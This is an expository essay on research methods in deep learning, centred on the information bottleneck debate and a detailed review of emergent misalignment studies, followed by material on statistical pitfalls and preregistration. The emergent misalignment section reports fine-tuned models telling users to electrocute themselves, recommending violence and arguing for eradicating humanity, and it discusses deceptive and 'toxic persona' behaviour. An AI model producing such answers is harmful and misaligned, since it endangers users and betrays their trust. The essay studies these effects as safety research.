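The information bottleneck theory was much broader, and its general form failed when tested. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby described training in terms of mutual information, which measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. For a hidden layer with activations *T*, they tracked how much information *T* carries about the input *X*, written *I*(*X*;*T*), and about the label *Y*, written *I*(*T*;*Y*).

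They reported that training has two phases. The network first fits the labels, and *I*(*T*;*Y*) rises. Then, over a much longer period, *I*(*X*;*T*) falls as the network discards details of the input that it doesn't need. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that compression is why deep networks generalise. If so, compression should occur in ordinary networks that generalise well and should depend on that randomness.

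The networks in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main experiment took 12 binary values as input, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, or 12 bits of information. As long as every input produces even slightly different activations, a layer contains all 12 bits, and the exact mutual information stays constant throughout training. Instead of computing it exactly, they sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and treated inputs whose activations fell into the same bins as indistinguishable.

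The effect of binning depends on the activation function. The experiments used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, multiplies it by a weight, and applies tanh.

| Input | tanh, weight 1 | tanh, weight 5 | ReLU, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.987 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.9999 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | almost 1 | 7.5 |
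| 2.0 | 0.96 | almost 1 | 10.0 |

With a weight of 1, the four outputs fall into four different bins, which gives 2 bits. Increasing the weight to 5 puts them all in the top bin, which gives 0 bits. The unit seems to have compressed its input, but only the weight has changed. A ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero, has no upper limit, so its outputs here move further apart as the weight grows, and bins of the same width would still separate them.

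Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested the theory in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They reproduced the compression phase with tanh, but mostly did not find it with ReLU, which is far more common in practice, even though the ReLU networks generalised. In linear networks, where they could calculate both the information and the error on new data, they found that compression and generalisation could each occur without the other. They also trained tanh networks with full-batch gradient descent, which removes the random choice of examples at each step, and the compression phase still appeared.

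The tests addressed different parts of the theory. The ReLU result counted against the claim that compression is a universal phase of training. The linear network result counted against the claim that compression causes generalisation, and the full-batch result counted against the claim that randomness causes compression. Saxe and colleagues found that networks can discard information irrelevant to the task, but this happened while the networks were fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards, and the networks' total information about the input could keep rising.

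Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed these results in the public review of the paper. They argued that ReLU networks do compress, and that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information badly. Others could check this claim, because if it was true, a better estimator should reveal compression in ReLU networks.

Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues tried this in 2019 with bins that adapted to the range of each network's activations. They found that compression does not require a bounded activation function, which supports part of the reply. But the amount of compression varied greatly between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer was positively correlated with generalisation. These results support a much weaker claim than the one from 2017.

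In the same year, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues clarified what the earlier experiments had measured. As explained above, exact mutual information is uninformative in a network without internal noise. The binned estimate instead shows whether the activations for different inputs cluster together, as those for inputs from the same class often do during training. A 2020 review by Bernhard Geiger similarly concluded that the compression in such plots is often geometric and not necessarily a loss of information. The original observation was therefore real in some networks but needed a different description.

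Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues later defended a more modest claim in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023). They proved bounds on the error on new data that depend on how much information a network keeps about its input, and concluded that limiting this information is one way to control the error but not a necessary one. A network that generalises without compression therefore contradicts the 2017 theory but is compatible with this one. Refuting the newer result would require finding a mistake in the proof, but experiments can still test whether the bounds are tight enough to be useful for real networks.

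## What does the loop look like on a recent case?

Research on emergent misalignment has gone through most of the loop in less than two years. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples and then gives harmful answers to a broad range of questions. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on new examples, which companies often do to adapt it to a task. The research followed Hobbhahn's steps only roughly, because different groups worked on several of them at once.

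### The observation

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues had found the effect by accident. *Nature* published their paper in January 2026.

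Further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, so the insecure code was not the only possible cause. Betley and colleagues used matched controls, including a dataset of secure code, and these did not produce the effect. Later work, such as *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reused the insecure and secure code datasets.

Most later studies also kept the original operational definition. Researchers ask the model a few open-ended questions, often eight, many times each. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, which excludes gibberish.

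Two people who apply this definition may get different numbers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and different rules for scores that fall exactly on a threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A gap of that size between two papers may therefore come entirely from differences in scoring.

The small number of questions is a separate problem. The 400 answers come from only eight questions, with fifty answers to each. A model that gives misaligned answers to one question 80% of the time, and never to the other seven, has the same overall rate as a model that gives them 10% of the time on every question. Sampling more answers to the same questions would measure that rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show how either model would answer a new question.

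### Mapping the conditions

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced cleaner examples of the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Models trained on insecure code often gave confused answers, and these datasets led to more coherent ones. The effect appeared in several model families and sizes, and even after a tiny change to the model. Turner and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains only a small addition to it:

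*W* + *s* · *BA*

Here *s* is a constant, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, training then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. One rank-1 addition in one place in the network was enough to cause broad misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the tests to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers, and trained three copies of GPT-4o with different seeds on each set. Training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible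 as the ordinary one, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning causes misalignment merely by removing safety training.

They also ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning simply copies the attitude of the model that wrote the training data. The harmful answers usually come from a language model instructed to be wrong or harmful, and subtle features of its text might carry that attitude over. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model being trained writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with scores that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it still became broadly misaligned.

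The results are less clear for text written by people. Wang and colleagues found that such text caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two datasets from an online chemistry forum, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for ugly music, and 5.88% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. So a low rate of misalignment after harmful fine-tuning may reflect how unusual the data are as much as how harmful they are.

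In most of the experiments by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. Two datasets can therefore appear to have different effects only because the model learned one more thoroughly.

Domingues and colleagues drew the widest map so far, with 8 open models and 13 datasets. They replaced the single rate with eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and hallucination, and tested them on 3,202 items. They left out any item on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice isn't generalising when it gives more bad medical advice. For each behaviour they measured the shift

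Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2. The models already scored between 46% and 70% on deception before fine-tuning, so the large deception shifts are partly due to the formula.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Twelve of the 13 datasets had matched benign controls, whose shifts were near zero. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so part of its shift may come from lost capability rather than misalignment. After training on the original insecure-code dataset, the eight models averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, even though the dataset raised discrimination by 0.18 on the new scale. Across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rate on Betley's questions tracked the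 average shift fairly well (rank correlation 0.84), but models with identical rates often differed in which behaviours had changed.

Qwen3.8-27B may not be immune, despite this result. Domingues and colleagues suspect its architecture explains the result, because their LoRA set-up reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. They also trained each combination only once, at a single learning rate of 0.00001. In another paper, discussed below, a learning rate five times higher made the related Qwen3.6-27B give misaligned answers more than 60% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether Qwen3.8-27B still appears immune at other learning rates.

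### Three ways to look inside

Three groups proposed mechanisms in 2025, and all of them found directions in the model's activations. They measured different things, however.

Anna Soligo and colleagues started from the answers of misaligned models. In each layer they calculated

*v* = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

and compared the directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most of the similarities were above 0.8. Removing the direction from a model's activations reduced misalignment, even when the direction came from a different fine-tuned model. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different harmful datasets lead to a shared representation of misalignment.

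Runjin Chen and colleagues started from character traits. They recorded a model's activations under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be kind, and called the difference a persona vector. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the model along that vector. This movement correlated strongly with how much the model's answers showed the trait. They suggested comparing training data with persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

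Wang and colleagues looked for features that cause misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They fitted a feature dictionary of 2.1 million patterns to GPT-4o's activations on text from its pretraining data. Using 44 test questions, they found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest of these ten represented what they called a toxic persona. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. That is better evidence than the effect of adding it, because they had selected the features for that effect. A "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of the reasoning models they trained.

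None of these measurements explains why training produces a broad change when a narrow one, such as learning only to give bad medical advice, would fit the data. In a 2026 paper, Soligo and colleagues argued that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable, so training finds it more easily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning rate schedules while training on risky financial advice, to see whether any would avoid the broad solution. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar or lower training loss. This result fits the argument but covers only a few possible training methods.

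### Length and the missing phase transition

Some accounts of emergent misalignment made it look like a switch. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, and Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested both ideas by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the cycle in the opposite order.

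Rao and colleagues first found that 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and that it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. Realignment seemed to have made the model immune to this training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again, and they concluded that the apparent rapid realignment was largely due to answer length. They did not establish why length has this effect.

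This shows which control a claim about realignment needs, though it doesn't directly refute the result from Wang and colleagues, who used a different model and different data. A low score after realignment can also mislead. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that later benign fine-tuning can keep misalignment from showing up on general questions while it persists on prompts that resemble the original training data.

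To look for the sharp transition, Rao and colleagues tracked the vectors in a rank-1 LoRA addition. At each step, they drew one arrow from the current vector to its value five steps earlier and another to its value five steps later. The arrows' cosine similarity is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has just reversed. The similarity spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in behaviour. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

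Despite the title of their paper, Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment itself. Their results are evidence against rapid, lasting realignment and against this particular internal signal. They used one base model and the usual eight questions, mostly with one dataset, so the transition might still occur in other models. As with emergent abilities, a score with a fixed threshold can make a gradual change in behaviour look sudden, which makes it harder to say when a transition should have occurred.

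### Distance from the training data

A month later, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, proposed that the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. They represented each prompt by the original model's activations at its last token, and averaged these over the training prompts to get a centre μ. The distance of a new prompt with activations *x* is

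*d* = 1 − cos(*x*, μ)

They calculated this before any harmful fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers to 822 prompts from 0 to 100 for evilness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to prompts closer to the centre tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

The correlation of −0.73 may overstate how well the prediction holds for single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If that variation is independent between prompts, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. Li and colleagues also reported the best layer for each combination, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang,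 Weckauff and colleagues found separate support without this grouping. They fitted a statistical model to the later alignment scores of individual questions, and could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores from activations before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues considered whether distance is only a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. The two were not strongly related for the insecure-code dataset, but more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data for the three advice datasets, so the confound remains for those three.

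So they rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content. For example, they turned medical questions into requests to complete a Python function, with the bad advice inside the code. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They explain this by saying that advice-seeking data is more similar to the test questions. But they report drops for every dataset, including insecure code rewritten as advice, where their explanation predicts a rise. Rewriting may also change the length of the answers, which Rao and colleagues had just shown can matter.

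Li and colleagues then tested the distance measure by adding random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changes their meaning but often changed how evil the answers were. Distance predicted almost none of these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. They refined the hypothesis by fitting a direction in the original model's activations that best predicted evilness on the 822 prompts. This direction predicted the effects of the added tokens with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, and those of paraphrases with 0.33 to 0.42. The revised hypothesis makes a prediction on new data, so it is more than an ad hoc fix, but it is less simple than the original. It also requires scored answers from a fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to predict evilness before the first training run.

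All these results are limited by the judge, whose scores on 200 answers had a correlation of 0.60 with those of human annotators. This agreement is only moderate, though Li and colleagues call the judge reliable. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, so their account has not been tested on the reinforcement learning experiments.

### Is there one direction, or one persona?

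Li and colleagues also repeated Soligo's comparison with a wider range of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, close to the original finding, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, even the directions from medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

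An intervention confirmed the difference. After fine-tuning on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. Soligo's claim therefore seems to hold among datasets with a similar format and to fail between some whose formats differ.

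Their argument against personas is weaker. They instructed the original models to be evil and, unlike in the fine-tuned models, found no consistent relation between distance and evilness. They concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But an instruction is present in every conversation, while fine-tuning might activate a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. Distance would then predict where the persona appears, and both accounts could be right. Deciding this would require measuring the persona feature at different distances.

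In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all of them would be below 1 in 1,000.

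They tested whether the heads matter by replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs. As a baseline, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
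| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how much the receiving model preferred supplied misaligned answers to aligned ones. The copied outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on this preference. The heads therefore play a similar role in all three models, but they are not the whole mechanism, since some misaligned answers remain in the table.

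The evidence comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, one seed per dataset and nine test prompts. All three datasets use the advice format, and Li and colleagues had already found similar directions within that format. The experiment therefore extends Soligo's account from directions to components but doesn't answer the objection about format. Haseeb and Tahir do not cite either critique. A fourth model trained on insecure code would be a more demanding test.

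### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

The most recent rival explanation attributes misalignment to the model's own beliefs rather than to harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) created harmless wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the mathematics answers, the misalignment rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the model had given the wrong answers less probability before fine-tuning.

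Making answers more wrong could have other effects, so they also changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts, they wrote two datasets that assert the same falsehood. One used answers from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other used answers from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. After training on these datasets, they used a truthfulness probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the real fact as true. Except for one fact about Pluto, models that represented the real fact more strongly as true were more misaligned. The story dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

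Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected the two versions onto Chen's persona vectors and got about the same result for both. The projections separated false data from true data but did not show which false dataset would do more damage, so the vectors would fail here as the screening tool Chen and colleagues proposed.

The two versions still differ in more than belief. One set of answers came from a model instructed to conceal the truth, and traces of that instruction could remain in its answers. The account also seems to conflict with a result from Wang and colleagues. They found that subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect ones, even though a model should disbelieve the obviously incorrect ones more strongly. Grading may explain part of that difference, because they counted absurd answers as incoherent, and obviously incorrect training data produced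 more of them.

### The claims that remain

By late 2026, there was good evidence that narrow harmful fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, but researchers had not settled on one of several explanations. The claims below restate these explanations so that two people could test them. The thresholds are illustrative, and each test uses one named open model, ten seeds per condition and several hundred prompts on subjects outside the training data.

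1. **Harmful content has an effect of its own.** Fine-tune the model on harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, with equal lengths, and repeat the comparison with both sets rewritten as code. Harmful answers should raise the misalignment rate by at least 10 points more than harmless ones in both formats. A difference below 2 points in either format would count against the claim.
2. **Distance predicts which prompts are affected.** Choose the layer before training, use a new dataset, and calculate the correlation across single prompts. It should be −0.3 or stronger among prompts that are about equally open-ended. The claim fails if the correlation is weaker than −0.1.
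3. **The shared mechanism crosses formats.** Find the misalignment direction in a model trained on bad advice and remove it from one trained on insecure code. The misalignment rate should fall by at least half, compared with less than a tenth for a random direction. If it falls by less than a fifth, or rises as it did in Olmo, the claim applies only within a format.
4. **A persona carries the effect.** In the fine-tuned model, hold the toxic persona feature at the value it had on the same prompt before fine-tuning. The misalignment rate should fall by at least three quarters, both near the training data and far from it. A fall of less than a quarter, or an equal fall from holding random features of similar strength, would favour an explanation without a persona.
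5. **Disbelief causes misalignment.** Teach one copy of the model a set of false facts through encyclopedia-style articles, and give another copy articles of the same length on unrelated subjects. Check with a probe that only the first copy believes the false facts, then fine-tune both on identical answers that assert them. The first copy should end up with at most half the misalignment rate of the second. Because the answers are the same, traces of the instructions used to write them could not explain the difference. If the two rates are within a tenth of each other, disbelief is not the cause.

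## Why can careful experiments still mislead?

A researcher might run these tests of emergent misalignment with ten seeds per condition, well-tuned learning rates and a random network for comparison. Her conclusion can be wrong even if every run is sound, because she still has to choose which numbers to look at, what to compare them with and which results to publish. Each choice can favour the answer she hopes for.

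### Choices made after seeing the results

A researcher testing whether an internal measurement predicts misalignment has to choose a layer, a checkpoint, a metric and a dataset. With 12 layers, 10 checkpoints, 3 metrics and 4 datasets, there are 1,440 possible analyses. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom. They do little harm if she makes them in advance, but after seeing the results she will tend to pick the analysis that supports her hypothesis, often without noticing.

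*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows how the framing of a question can change the conclusion, using the task of predicting how often people would re-post a message on social media. A model predicted whether a message would get at least 10 re-posts with close to 100% accuracy. The same type of model, on the same data, explained only about 35% of the variance in the number of re-posts. The high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because few messages reach 10 re-posts. If one in a hundred does, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. A researcher who tried both versions could easily publish the first as a success and drop the second.

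Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates a result. Suppose a network's measured accuracy at 20 checkpoints varies independently around the same true value, with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the 20 will average about 0.9 points above the true value. The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on validation data and then measure accuracy once on separate test data. Adjusting the model after a disappointing test score undoes this protection.

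When there is no good reason to prefer one analysis, the researcher can report all the reasonable ones, for instance by plotting the effect at every layer. In Li and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, the pattern appears in many layers, which is stronger evidence than the figures for the best layer.

### Twenty tests at the 5% level

A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false positive whenever there is no real effect. If she tests 20 independent measures and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is

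1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A researcher who tests 20 independent measures at a 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false positive when there are no real effects. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each measure then has to pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive falls to 4.9%, but she will miss more of the small effects that are real. If the measures overlap, as accuracy and loss on the same examples do, the uncorrected chance of a false positive is lower than 64%, so the correction is stricter than necessary.

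A researcher who corrects for multiple tests has to count the ones she abandoned along the way. Particle physicists call the problem of false positives from many tests the look-elsewhere effect, and Forde and Paganini list it among the statistical topics that machine learning could take from physics. The problem is severe in interpretability research, where researchers can examine a huge number of components. If someone tested each of the 2.1 million features in the dictionary that Wang and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o, she could expect about 105,000 false positives at the 5% level. A practical solution is to split the data, screen all the features on one half and test only the best 20 on the other half. The second stage then needs a correction for 20 tests instead of 2.1 million.

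### Two curves that drift together

Many quantities rise or fall steadily during training, so almost any two of them are correlated. Suppose two unrelated measurements each rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100 checkpoints, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. If *V* is the variance due to the trend and σ² the variance of the noise, their correlation is about

*V* / (*V* + σ²) = 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.01) = 0.89

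Two measurements can correlate only because they share a trend, even though neither affects the other. The prime count that Jeffares and van der Schaar invented tracks test accuracy during grokking in much the same way.

Subtracting a straight-line trend does not always remove a false correlation between two curves, because curves can also drift without following a straight line. The statistician Udny Yule called such false correlations "nonsense-correlations" in 1926. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard test at the 5% level found a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs.

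Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 separate runs. For two curves without a trend, a common approximation for the effective number of observations is

*n*_eff = *n* · (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between neighbouring checkpoints in each curve. If both are 0.95, then 100 checkpoints count as about five.

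One way to check whether two curves have more in common than drift is to correlate their changes from one checkpoint to the next. In the straight-line example, this correlation is about zero because the trend adds the same amount to every change. However, taking differences magnifies measurement noise and can hide an effect that appears only after a delay.

One way to check whether two curves are linked is to train with several seeds and pair the first curve from one run with the second curve from another. If the mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the real ones, the correlation gives no evidence of a link within each run. With three seeds there are only six ways to pair the curves, so the correct pairing would correlate most strongly by chance 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the 120 possible pairings with five seeds. But if one quantity drives the other and all runs follow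 nearly the same course, the mismatched pairs will also correlate strongly, and the check will miss the link.

The most reliable test is to change one quantity and see whether the other changes, as Truong and colleagues did when they fixed the weight norm of their networks at chosen values.

### Hypotheses written after the results

Hobbhahn's loop begins with observation, so most hypotheses in this kind of research come after some results. That is harmless unless a researcher presents the observation that suggested her hypothesis as a test of it. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. The hypothesis could not have failed on those data, because she built it to fit them.

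In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) suspects that computer science researchers often alternate between designing, programming and running an experiment, so the protocol takes shape alongside the results. The remedy is to keep exploring separate from testing. Forde and Paganini call poking around to see what happens "explorimentation" and consider it appropriate early on. A paper should label such results as exploratory, and a new experiment should then test the hypothesis they suggested.

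In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that papers often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples was batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread over the current batch. The 2015 paper that introduced it attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the paper never made clear how to measure this shift, yet others repeated the explanation as fact.

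In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the conjecture that batch normalisation helps training by making each layer's inputs more stable. They added constantly changing random noise after each batch normalisation layer, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy networks still trained about as well as those with ordinary batch normalisation. The original conjecture was reasonable to publish, but the paper should have labelled it as a conjecture and included a measurement that could have counted against it.

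### Testing a hypothesis on the network that suggested it

The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose none of them matters for some task, so the measured effect of ablating each one is only noise, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The largest of the 144 measured effects will still be about 2.6 points on average. A researcher who picks that head and reports its effect on the same prompts will seem to have found an important component, but its effect on new prompts will average zero.

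New prompts protect only against noise in the choice of prompts. A wider claim needs a wider test.

| Claim | What to hold back for the test | What the test could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| This head matters for this task in this network | New prompts, including some with different wording | The head may exist only in this network |
| Networks trained this way develop such a head | Networks trained from new seeds | The head may depend on the architecture or the data |
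| Language models in general develop such a head | Models from other developers | Different developers often use similar designs and data |

A researcher cannot test a hypothesis about a particular head, such as the third head in layer 5, on a network trained from a new seed, because the same computation may occur in a different head. She has to describe the head by what it does and fix a procedure for finding it. For example, she could predict that the head that attends most strongly to the token after an earlier copy of the current token will always matter for induction. She then runs the whole procedure, including the search, on networks she has not yet examined.

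Researchers can also easily overcount their networks. Ten fine-tuned copies of one language model share nearly everything the model learned in pretraining. They show how much the outcome depends on the fine-tuning seed, but they count as one network for a claim about pretraining.

### Results that nobody publishes

A field can reach a wrong conclusion even if each researcher analyses her own data correctly. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 are right, and their experiments detect 80% of real effects. At the 5% significance level, they get on average 8 correct positive results and 4.5 false ones. If they publish only the positive results, 36% of the published findings are false. If the experiments use so few seeds that they detect only 30% of real effects, 60% are false.

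*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) identifies publication bias as a key problem in both psychology and machine learning. In psychology, a meta-analysis found a suspicious number of results just below the 5% significance threshold. In machine learning, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues argue in *The pre-registration workshop* that rewarding only the best benchmark scores leads researchers to omit their failures, which other groups then unknowingly repeat.

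Registered reports are a more direct remedy. Reviewers judge the question and methods before there are any results, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Forde and Paganini cite a study of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which reported negative results. This may partly reflect which hypotheses people choose to submit in this format, but it suggests that many negative results exist and that researchers will publish them if they can.

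Replication can also reveal what the first publication left out. In 2026, Domingues and colleagues trained open models on the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiments and got almost no misaligned answers to the original questions. The first experiments used GPT-4o, so the new result limits the scope of the finding but doesn't refute it. Gupta and colleagues showed the same year that the rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the judge and the scoring rule. These two cases don't show how often findings in deep learning fail to replicate.

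A broader survey by Vranješ and Niggemann looked at methods instead of outcomes. It checked papers from a major AI conference in 2023 for eleven practices, including replication runs, confidence intervals and statistical tests. No paper used all eleven, but some of the practices, such as cross-validation, do not suit every experiment. The survey's sample is described as 100 randomly selected papers, although the ranges listed are two consecutive blocks that contain 97.

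### Preregistration in practice

Preregistration addresses several of these problems. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) defines it as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before you start the study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that the plan gets a public time stamp and that the final paper reports any departures from it. Some people use the term only for plans that reviewers have approved. Without review, a plan still exposes later changes to the analysis, but the researcher can choose not to publish a disappointing study.

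Hofman and colleagues adapted the method to machine learning with a two-part form. Before training, the researcher writes down the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. Before using the test data, she records the final model, its hyperparameters and seeds, any changes to the first part, and whether she has already looked at the test data. She can improve the model between the two parts.

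Six PhD students tried a preregistration form while working on a task to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. During training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if test accuracy were lower than expected, three students said they would respect the plan. The other three described steps that involved using the test data again, which would bias the result unless they reported it. Five of the six saw clear value in the form. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show that preregistration makes results more accurate, but it shows that filling in a form isn't enough to teach people why they should use test data only once.

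After a small trial of pre-registration in computer vision in 2019, the NeurIPS conference hosted larger ones in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without confirmatory experiments and ran the experiments after acceptance. The 2020 proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 full papers. The 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, with results due the following spring. Three of them appear as published papers in dblp's bibliography, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021).

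The missing seven do not prove that failures were hidden, since their authors may have run out of time or published elsewhere. But a promise to publish any result helps only if the authors finish the work, and a disappointing early result is an obvious reason to stop. The organisers called the 2020 edition a successful pilot. Their *Opening remarks* (2021) summarised positive and negative results from earlier papers, but the talk's abstract gives no numbers.

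A more recent example shows how enforcement can fail. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result on small language models. The researchers had written a script to enforce their preregistration, but later discovered that they had never connected it to the project and found no evidence that it had ever run. They also kept a catalogue of every idea they tried, including the ones they abandoned. Each idea needs an entry with its lessons, and nobody may delete entries. Such a catalogue deals with unpublished failures better than a plan for a single study does.

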